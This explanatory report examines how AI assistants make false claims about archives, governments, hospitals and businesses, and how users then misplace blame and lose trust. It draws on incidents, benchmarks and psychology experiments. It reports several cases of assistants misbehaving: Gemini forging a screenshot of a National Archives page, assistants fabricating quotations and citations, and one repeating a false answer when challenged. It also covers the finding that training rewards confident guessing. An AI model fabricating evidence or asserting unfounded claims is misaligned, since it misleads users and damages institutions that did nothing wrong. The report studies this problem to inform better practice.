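# False Claims by AI Assistants, Misplaced Blame and Trust in Institutions

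## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in their own words. The term covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and the summaries that search engines now place above their results. Many of their answers are about hospitals, government offices, archives or companies, and some of these answers are false. An assistant may give the wrong fee for a public service, or attribute to an institution a statement it never made. The user then often takes the matter up with the institution because, unlike the company behind the assistant, it has a front desk. Researchers have only begun to test directly whether people then blame the institution and trust it less.

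The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, has encountered this problem in its archives. In its *Important notice*, which Library Learning Space (2026) dates to December 2025, it warned researchers that chatbots may make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and entire online platforms. Such an output is called a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement by an AI model with no basis in its sources or in fact. The ICRC mostly gave practical advice, such as starting from the official online catalogue, but it also wrote that if nobody can find a reference, "this does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information." The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have generated the reference.

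Archives have trouble proving that a record does not exist. Sarah Falls, who heads researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that her staff find it "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A letter in a box may leave no trace in any catalogue, unlike a published book, which leaves traces in many. Emilia Marcyk of the Michigan State University Libraries said similarly in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she can show a patron that an article is missing from the place where a real one ought to appear, but she cannot prove definitively that it does not exist.

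Falls estimates that ChatGPT generated about 15% of the reference questions emailed to her library. Only some of those questions contain invented citations. The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any use of AI. It also plans to limit the time its staff spend on checking. A patron who already suspects the library is hiding something could take that limit as confirmation.

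How often patrons accuse librarians of hiding things is less clear than the press coverage suggests. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* mentions the accusation in its headline, but the article describes only patrons who do not accept that a record does not exist. Alison Macrina directs the Library Freedom Project, which trains library workers on technology and ethics. She told the news site 404 Media that patrons get defensive about chatbots' recommendations and that librarians sense a "lack of trust" from patrons, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*.

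Macrina was drawing on early results from a survey by her organisation. *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026) later presented preliminary findings from 555 library workers, who reported hallucinated materials, "unquestioning belief in AI summaries" and patrons who are less likely to ask a librarian for help. Wilson gave no percentages for these answers. The call for responses, *LFP - AI in Libraries Survey* (2025), had announced a "skeptical approach toward AI adoption" and a focus on harms, which probably drew more worried librarians than contented ones. The library cases are therefore good evidence that people bring invented references to librarians and that some of them argue, but weak evidence of how many people end up thinking worse of the library.

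### The parties

A case like this involves four parties. The user asks a question, and the assistant generates an answer. The developer is the company that builds and runs the assistant, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Google for Gemini. The institution is the hospital, public body or firm that the answer is about. Official information is anything the institution publishes or its staff say on its behalf.

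Much depends on who runs the assistant. An outside assistant belongs to a company other than the institution it describes. A family historian named Lyn James used one when she asked Gemini to find the will of a Francis Beaton in the UK's National Archives. According to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My 'methodology' was a series of errors*, Gemini gave her four reference numbers, and the Archives' own catalogue showed that all four belonged to the wills of other men. When she asked for an image of the search result, Gemini generated a fake screenshot of the Archives' website, with the wrong logo and the word "Archives" misspelt. A better forgery would have passed for official information. The National Archives had no hand in any of it. (Under further questioning, Gemini did output that the record was not in that series. The ICRC's description of chatbots as unable to indicate that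 information is missing is therefore too strong.)

An institution's own assistant is one it offers to the public under its own name. Carnegie Mellon University's library built one called ScottAI. In February 2026 a user asked it whether the library had an audiobook streaming service, and ScottAI answered that it did. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) explains that the program had found a 2019 news article on the library's site and treated it as current. When the user questioned the answer, ScottAI repeated it. The library chose the software, supplied the source and put its name on the result.

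### Three ways an error can hurt an institution

In a **believed error**, the user accepts a false claim and thinks worse of the institution for something it did not do. The institution may never hear of it. The nearest documented case in health care concerns a doctor rather than a hospital. In Search Engine Land's *Doctor*, a physician named Hope describes a Google AI summary that falsely said he had profited from selling sick notes and had faced professional discipline. He does not know how long the summary was online or how many people believed it. A public body can be just as unaware of an error. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* reports that Google's top result for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, was at one point the phone number of a private citizen, who received voicemails about erratic drivers. A caller who heard nothing back could easily have concluded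 that the police ignored the report.

In a **disputed error**, the user acts on a false claim, the institution denies it, and the user doubts the institution. The ICRC wrote to counter this kind of doubt, which companies also face. Google's AI described a deal that Stefanina's, a family restaurant in Missouri, had never offered, in which a customer who bought a small pizza could get a second for $4. PMQ's *Family-Owned Pizzeria Beleaguered With Angry Customers When Google AI Goes Rogue* quotes a Facebook post in which the owners said that customers were yelling at employees and that the restaurant would not honour the specials.

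In a **noticed error**, the user learns that the claim was false but still blames the institution named in it. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) gives an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone who wants to set up a small charity searches for the cost, and an AI summary gives £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, the real fees for incorporating a company have been £124 by post and £100 online. The user finds this out when it is time to pay. One participant in the department's user research asked what else the government had out there that was "designed to trip you up".

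| | Hospital | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed error | A patient reads of an infection outbreak that never happened and books elsewhere. | A caller leaves a report at a wrong number and decides that the police do not respond. | A customer reads that a bank lost client data, which it did not, and closes the account. |
| Disputed error | A patient arrives for a walk-in clinic that does not exist and suspects the receptionist of turning people away. | A researcher requests an invented file and suspects the archive of withholding it. | Diners demand an invented pizza deal and yell at the staff who refuse it. |
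| Noticed error | A visitor learns that the visiting hours in an answer were wrong and faults the hospital for the confusion. | An applicant finds that the real fee is higher than the one in a search summary and faults the government. | A traveller learns that an airline never offered a certain refund and faults it for letting the claim spread. |

Only the pizza deal and the fee have a documented reaction. The other entries are illustrations, some based on real errors. An episode can move from one row to another. For example, if a diner comes to accept that Google's summary was wrong but still resents the restaurant, the episode moves from a disputed error to a noticed one.

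The three kinds of error differ in how easy they are to observe. A disputed error brings an angry person to the counter, and staff remember it and tell reporters. A believed error is usually invisible to the institution, because the patient simply does not book an appointment. Collections of anecdotes will therefore overstate the share of disputed errors and cannot show how common believed errors are.

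### Cause, responsibility and blame

This report separates three things that people confuse in everyday speech. A party *causes* an error, at least in part, if something it did or published led to the error. It is *responsible* if it had a duty to prevent the error and could reasonably have done so. It is *blamed* if somebody judges it to be at fault. Because blame is a person's judgment, surveys can measure it, and it can be mistaken.

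Blame is misplaced when it falls on a party that neither caused the error nor could reasonably have prevented it. This is true of the ICRC when a chatbot cites a document that never existed, and of Stefanina's, whose owners pointed out that they cannot control what Google posts. It is not true of Carnegie Mellon's library, which ran the assistant itself. A patron would also be right to blame a library if a librarian copied an answer from a chatbot and passed it on unchecked. Information Matters' *Library Workers in Times of Hype* (2025) warns library staff that each such failure risks eroding the patron's trust in the library.

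The charity fee is a harder case. The government's main page on registering a company was correct, but the summary had drawn on another GOV.UK page, which mentioned charities and was no longer maintained. The government was part of the cause because it had published the old figure and left it online. Whether it could reasonably have prevented the error is less clear. GOV.UK had 700,000 published pages in February 2024 and has grown since, so nobody can expect every page to be current. But when the department's staff looked for guidance pages with no owner, no update in five years and almost no readers, they found 150 straight away. Google's system also selected the abandoned page over the maintained one. Responsibility therefore seems to be shared, in which case blaming the government is not misplaced in the sense defined above. But people can blame the right party and still be wrong about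 what it did, as the participant was in suspecting that the pages had been designed to trip people up when they had only been neglected.

Much the same goes for an official page that is up to date but so unclear that a careful human reader could misread it. Outdated material is a harder case. Di Tunno, answering a reader's comment, noted that AI tools sometimes take figures from old press releases after the policy has changed. A press release was accurate when it was published, and an institution has good reason to keep it online. Many people would excuse the institution for the resulting error, but blaming it falls outside the definition of misplaced blame because it supplied the text. The definition is deliberately limited to cases in which the institution did nothing to bring the error about.

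A user who wrongly blames an archive for a missing document may still be reasoning sensibly from what they know, because archives do lose things. The National Archives' *Misfiled items* lists documents known to be in the wrong place, and the archive has kept such lists since the 1850s. The ICRC also has material that visitors cannot see. Its *Digitization of archives* reports that several series are being sent away for scanning, and its *Safeguarding archives* mentions collections closed to the public. A hallucinated file and a misfiled one look the same to the user, who has a plausible reference number but no document.

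### Trust and trustworthiness

Institutional trust, as used here, is the willingness to rely on an institution because one expects it to be competent, honest and well-meaning. The cases above involve doubts about different parts of that expectation. Someone who thinks the ICRC is withholding a file doubts its honesty. The research participant who spoke of being tripped up doubted the government's goodwill. A user who concludes that a hospital cannot keep track of its own opening hours doubts its competence, but may still think its staff are honest. A single survey question about "trust" would not distinguish these doubts.

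Blame and loss of trust can also occur separately. A customer may yell at a waiter over a pizza deal and still come back the next week. Library patrons may stop asking librarians for help because a chatbot is quicker, without holding anything against them. The library workers' report that patrons ask for less help is consistent with both this explanation and a loss of trust.

An institution is trustworthy if it actually is competent, honest and well-meaning. Trust in it can fall without any change in its trustworthiness, and that loss is undeserved. People then avoid a hospital that would have treated them well, or ignore sound advice. But if a hospital really does lose its records, a patient who trusts it less has learned something true. The user who relied less on ScottAI after the audiobook answer would also have been right to do so. A fall in trust therefore counts as a harm only when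 it is undeserved, and a study that measures the fall alone cannot show whether it was deserved.

### How many people use assistants

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots, and about half of those users do so daily. In August 2024, 33% said they had *ever* used one, which is a looser test, so the real growth may be larger. Even more adults, 60%, read AI search summaries, and another 10% are not sure whether they do. People choose to ask a chatbot, but a search summary appears above the results whether or not the reader wanted an AI answer.

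Some of this use is closely related to institutions. Among all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. The survey did not measure how often those questions concern a particular hospital, office or firm. It shows how many people in one country could encounter false claims about institutions. How many such claims they do encounter depends on how often assistants get institutions wrong.

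## How AI assistants come to make false claims about institutions

An assistant with web access answers in several steps. A search tool fetches pages, software selects passages from them, and a language model writes a reply with citations, using those passages and what it retained from training. For some questions, the assistant skips the search and relies on training alone. An error can enter at any of these steps, and where it enters affects who is to blame. An institution may have published the outdated page that an assistant used, but it had no part in a quotation that the model invented.

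### Recall from training

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a vast number of documents, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions fit. A fact that appears on only one page may have almost no effect on those numbers, unlike one that recurs on thousands, but the model still generates an answer when asked about it. When asked about visiting hours at a small hospital, it can give hours typical of small hospitals as fluently as it names the capital of France. Models are most likely to invent such details when little has been published about the subject.

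AI assistants sometimes invent statements and attribute them to institutions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists at such broadcasters graded assistants' answers about the news. When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, the answer included a quotation about support for affected employees, attributed to a city council spokesperson. The quotation was not in the BBC article that Perplexity cited, and the evaluators could not find it anywhere else. An assistant can therefore invent a quotation even when a web search has given it real articles to work from.

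An assistant can also invent a policy. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, quotes the same study's example of a ChatGPT answer that linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name.

Training text also goes out of date. Developers stop collecting it at some date, and later changes reach the model only through a search. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, a month after his death. In the same round of tests it named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general, though both had left office. Someone who sees only the answer often cannot tell whether an outdated fact came from training or from an old web page.

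### Finding pages and choosing passages

Searching the web often corrects outdated information, but it also returns old pages. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article whose date it left out. ScottAI's audiobook error also came from repeating an old page without its date.

A system can also choose the wrong page. A typical system splits pages into short passages, scores each for its similarity to the question and gives the model the few that score highest. These scores are a poor guide to whether a page is authoritative. The abandoned GOV.UK page with the old registration fee mentioned charities, which is probably why Google's system chose it for a question about starting one.

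The same scoring can merge two institutions with similar names. Several British cities have a St Mary's Hospital, and a passage about one matches a question about another fairly well. The answer could then combine one hospital's phone number with the other's address. None of the tests described below counted mergers separately, so they don't show how common mergers are. The nearest documented case involves public offices. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report a Washington Post test in which Claude, given an address in Wyoming, listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate. Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

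Much of what an assistant retrieves about an institution was published by someone else. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on about 1.57 million citations in AI answers about US election candidates. The candidates' own websites accounted for 4.6%, and local and regional news for 17%. The share from their own websites may be higher for hospitals and agencies, because the press writes about candidates constantly, but these institutions also depend on what directories, newspapers and forums publish about them.

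Some of those third parties use AI themselves. ChatGPT placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and Schaul and Duncan traced the mistake to myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and corrected the page. Before the correction, a user who checked the citation would have found the same wrong district on the page.

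### Composing the answer

An AI assistant can cite the right source and still misreport it. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in a British prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT stated that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. This small error makes the police look as if they acted only because the court forced them to. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

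Official pages are especially easy to garble because they contain many conditions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single government page may set out different requirements for people under 18 and for people who are not British citizens. A summary that leaves out such a condition can turn a correct rule into a false one. In a test for the British consumer organisation Which?, reported in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, Google's AI summary and Meta AI gave the impression that customers with slow broadband could leave any contract without penalty. Customers have that right only if their provider has signed a voluntary code run by Ofcom, the regulator. A customer of any other provider who acted on the answer would be demanding something the company had never promised.

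The false premise can also come from the user. The consumer group Which? asked AI assistants how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full amount. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

An assistant can also attribute a statement to the wrong source when it composes an answer. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how fires in Los Angeles had started, Gemini answered that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change. None of the five linked sources came from CBC, and CBC's evaluators could find such statements only in its interviews with experts. Gemini had presented the view of an outside expert as the broadcaster's own position. Similarly, if a newspaper quoted a surgeon, an assistant could present the remark as the policy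 of the surgeon's hospital.

Perplexity found nothing on the site of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but still stated that, according to the site, he had not.

### Citing sources

Citations often don't help readers catch these errors. The Finnish broadcaster Yle wrote of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched without supporting its claims. Some assistants generated plausible links to pages that had never existed, including pages on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a polarising topic would think it had removed the article without explanation. The ICRC's notice about invented archive references addresses the same suspicion.

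Gemini was far worse than its competitors at attributing claims to sources. The EBU and BBC report that 42% of its answers had no direct link to a source. Evaluators also noted that 54% of its answers used a phrase such as "according to" with a named broadcaster in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. No other assistant exceeded 4% on that measure. The test may have inflated the 54% figure, since every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini's answers followed this request only in their wording. People who ask questions without such a request may see fewer of these attributions.

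### Why assistants answer when they should abstain

Most of these errors would do little harm if assistants declined to answer when their evidence was weak. OpenAI researchers, quoted by the EBU and BBC, say assistants answer anyway because training and testing procedures "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty".

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. But for somebody who needs a hospital's emergency number, a wrong number is plainly worse than none. If the test instead deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, *p* must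 be above 75%. The OpenAI researchers suggest changing evaluations so that they no longer penalise uncertainty.

Web search seems to have made chatbots decline to answer even less often. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, and linked the change to real-time search. A search nearly always returns something a model can use to write an answer. Companies may also have a commercial motive, since Majithia and colleagues suggest that being seen as fallible could hurt a company in a competitive market, though they did not test this. The Open Data Institute, the British organisation where some of them work, concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions about government.

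Questions about elections are an exception. Gardner reports that 14% of responses to voting questions in English were refusals, error messages or non-answers, compared with 32% for the same questions in Spanish. In the Washington Post's test, chatbots failed to name a congressional district for 48% of addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts, mainly because they usually named none. Assistants can therefore decline to answer, but voters who aren't given a district still have to look it up.

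### How often the answers are wrong

*Government guidance.* The most systematic test of claims about a government is CitizenQuery-UK. Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions and reference answers from them, imitating how people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. This produced 22,066 pairs on subjects from benefits to childcare. They tested 11 models on the first public portion of 7,355 pairs, though four OpenAI models answered only 500. The models worked without web search, so the test measures recall from training and doesn't show whether retrieval would make the answers better or worse.

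A program split each answer into single claims, and another language model judged which of them the reference answer supported. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 1. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For example, if the reference has 10 facts and supports 12 of a model's 16 claims, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.86.

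| Model | Mean score | Median score | Questions declined | Claims beyond the reference's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

These five include the best and worst average scores. In all 11 models the median is higher than the mean, because most answers were good and a minority were very poor. A user cannot tell which kind they have received. Refusals were so rare that only Kimi K2's rate clearly exceeded the error rate of the program that detected them. Shorter answers did not help much. When the researchers supplied three sample answers as a guide, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored slightly lower.

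A true statement that is missing from the reference counts against the model, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that 13% of the claims were false. The judge may also have been lenient, since it was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4.5 Haiku's median score implies that the judge accepted at least 86% of the claims in a typical answer, although Haiku's answers averaged 16.6 more claims than reference texts of about 500 characters. Repetition could explain part of that, and the researchers' own check of 100 outputs found only minor disagreement between the judge and human graders. The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the absolute scores.

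The EBU and BBC study of news answers tested assistants as the public used them, with web access. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant issue in 45%. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

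The 45% figure often repeated in the press does not measure false claims about institutions. It includes answers that were correct but badly sourced, and Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems raises it. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is a closer measure, and the four assistants had similar rates, from 18% to 22%. But it covers news questions of every kind, many of which were not about an institution. The graders also worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants treat their journalism.

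The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The two rounds used slightly different methods and, for some assistants, different product versions. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in its coverage of an EBU appeal for tighter rules.

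*Voting.* For the 2026 US midterm elections, the group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

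The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. That is less than half the error rate, because many errors concern details that nobody would act on. The researchers assessed only the answers and did not follow voters to find out whether they believed them, or whom they blamed if they turned up on the wrong day.

The Washington Post's test was harder because it required facts about a particular address. Its reporters had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. Of the guides that named a congressional district, 22% named the wrong one. These made up roughly 11% of all guides. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the Post that it had strengthened its safeguards and arranged for a partner, Democracy Works, to supply Claude with official voting information. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, said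 it was looking into the results. Amazon stopped its Alexa assistant from making voter guides.

Newer models may well do better. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on a 2024 test in which most raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found error rates of 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in a first round of questions in late 2025. In a second round in early 2026, it found no verifiable factual errors from either, although many answers were incomplete. Yet in October 2026, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on one voting answer in ten. The tests used different questions and standards, so ChatGPT did not necessarily get worse, but a model with no errors found in one test can still get other questions wrong.

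### Small and local institutions

Local hospitals, small agencies and small firms seem more exposed to false claims than famous institutions at almost every step. Facts about them appear on few pages, so models learn them only weakly in training. A search finds little to outweigh an old directory entry. Fewer people know the right answer, so a wrong one can last longer before anyone complains.

This is an inference from how the systems work. None of the tests above compared the same assistants' answers to matched questions about local and famous institutions. The Post's results show that assistants often get local facts wrong, but its reporters did not test comparable questions about famous institutions.

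Fame may not offer an institution much protection. The wrong registration fee came from one of the best-known government websites in the world, partly because a site that large can contain abandoned pages, whereas a clinic with a single, well-kept page has none. In the EBU and BBC study, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The press had covered both subjects heavily, but the trade story was changing daily. This suggests that assistants should be fairly reliable on a hospital's phone number and much less so on its holiday opening hours. Famous institutions also attract far more questions, so assistants may make more false claims about them in total, even if each answer is less likely to be wrong.

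None of these tests measured how often assistants get a named hospital's services, opening hours or phone number wrong, although Which? included questions on health and diet among the 40 it put to six AI tools. Researchers could easily measure this by asking several assistants about a sample of large and small hospitals, then ringing the switchboards to check the answers.

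## Why people believe the assistant, even against the institution

A false answer about a hospital does little harm until somebody believes it. Most users could check it on the hospital's website or by calling its switchboard, but many don't. Psychologists were studying this habit decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, mostly in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where a person supervises a computer that monitors the instruments.

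Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other available information *automation bias*. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, draw two explanations from this research: people assume that the machine is better at the task than they are, and they avoid mental effort when they can. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire, even though the other gauges look normal. It can also lead to errors of omission, as when a pilot misses a real fault because no alarm sounded.

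Workload and a system's past reliability both affect how well people notice its failures. In a flight-simulation study from 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed many of the system's failures, especially if its reliability had been constant. They caught far more when monitoring it was their only task.

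Errors of commission take almost the same form in chat. For example, someone reads in a chatbot's answer that a clinic opens on Sundays and drives there without checking the clinic's own page, which was one click away. The parallel is looser for errors of omission, because nobody expects a chatbot to sound an alarm. But a user can still miss what an answer leaves out, such as the condition that limits which broadband customers may leave a contract without penalty.

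A person looking up visiting hours has other things on their mind, as a pilot does, though they are less busy. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that users are usually trying to finish a task, and that people in cooperative conversation seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

A flight crew will eventually notice many of a monitoring system's failures, but a user who never checks an assistant's answers has no record of its errors, so the answers can all seem correct.

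### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments to test how much a record of errors matters, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

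On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows the share of participants who ended up choosing the model's answer on the fifth question.

| Participants | Initial view on the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Model had always been right | Model had been right half the time | Model had always been wrong |
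|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 97 students | Sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 140 US adults | Sure, half of them correct | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% in the fourth row is not statistically significant. The rates for unsure participants overstate the model's influence, because about 40% of them would have switched by chance. But among students who saw no feedback and were sure of a correct answer, nearly half switched to the model's answer after it had been wrong four times in a row. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct.

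In the third experiment, students who got no feedback accepted the model's answer in 81% of their early disagreements with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted its false claims were no more wary of it at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. By the same logic, a nurse who spots a wrong phone number for her own ward might still believe the next answer about another hospital.

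People's resistance to false claims depended heavily on how confident they were in their initial answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true claim was only about one percentage point more persuasive than a false one when people were 50% sure of that answer, but 17 points more persuasive when they were 90% sure. People mostly ask an assistant about an institution because they don't know the answer, so their confidence will usually be low. Participants who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no better at resisting false claims, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better.

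Polls showing low trust in AI may therefore be falsely reassuring, because a low opinion of an assistant doesn't stop people from following it. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults and found that only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. About a third of recent users trust it either strongly or "somewhat", PBS reported. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still sided with it in 61% of the final disagreements.

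These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary assistant would change people's minds. The model was instructed to persuade, whereas an assistant that gets a hospital's fees wrong isn't trying to persuade anyone. The students also earned nothing for being right and had little reason to defend their answers to science puzzles. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a single message stating the model's answer, it changed only 17% of minds, compared with 42% for conversations. A search summary that states a fee is closer to that message than to a conversation.

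### What a search summary can do

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on publicly debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries appeared at either the top or the middle of the page.

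Attitudes moved toward the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a summary ended up further in its direction than about 60% of those who saw none. The effect is modest, but it came from one page of search results. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do (*d* = 0.21) and which policies they supported (*d* = 0.23). Summaries about benefits had no significant effect on either, but the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in this, so it is weak evidence that summaries about harms affect intentions and policy support more.

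Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Attitudes shifted more among people with higher general trust in AI. People who knew less about the issue were also easier to sway, but only with summaries about benefits. If that also held for claims about institutions, small ones would be at a disadvantage because few readers know anything about them. Xu and colleagues did not test such claims. Their summaries took sides on contested issues, and opinions on those are probably easier to change than a belief about whether a hospital had an outbreak.

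### Why warnings do so little

Nearly every assistant carries a notice that it can make mistakes. A review of 18 studies by Blanchard and colleagues helps explain why these notices achieve little. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and acting on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A user can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies looked at whether people acted on the answers, but only six looked at checking and two at scepticism, so they provide much stronger evidence that people follow wrong answers than of why they do.

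General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Links to sources worked better, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations can backfire, since they made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, but few studies have tried them. *But it sounded confident* similarly found that disclaimers made users of a medical chatbot only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion. A tentative tone hardly mattered, because people rated the chatbot as confident regardless.

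The review found few direct studies of people using institutions' own assistants in real settings. One experiment, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), tested community health workers in India on cases with a fairly clear answer. The workers followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. They rejected correct advice 9.5% of the time when the chatbot appeared to belong to the health department, and 25% of the time when it presented itself as a friend. This suggests that an official name makes people more likely to believe an assistant, which is useful when the answer is right but may also lead them to believe an institution's assistant when it is wrong.

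### When people reject the machine

Other research has found the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people rely on a computer less than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. People tolerate errors by algorithms less than similar errors by humans. But other studies have found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give a computer's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

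Jones and colleagues found signs of both in their last experiment, which also used human advisers. People started out much readier to believe the model, siding with it in 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for the humans. They also penalised it more for errors. In final disagreements, people sided with a model that had always been right 90% of the time, and with one that had been right only half the time 55% of the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Even so, people sided with the error-prone model slightly more often than with human advisers who had a perfect record.

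In medicine, whether people favour AI seems to depend on whether they are judging the source of the advice or its text. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* summarises a growing body of research showing that people prefer advice from doctors to advice from AI. One proposed reason is that they expect a machine to overlook what is unique about them. Yet *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI answers to medical questions were often judged more complete or more helpful than doctors' answers. Someone can prefer doctors in general and still find a chatbot's long answer more convincing than a doctor's short one.

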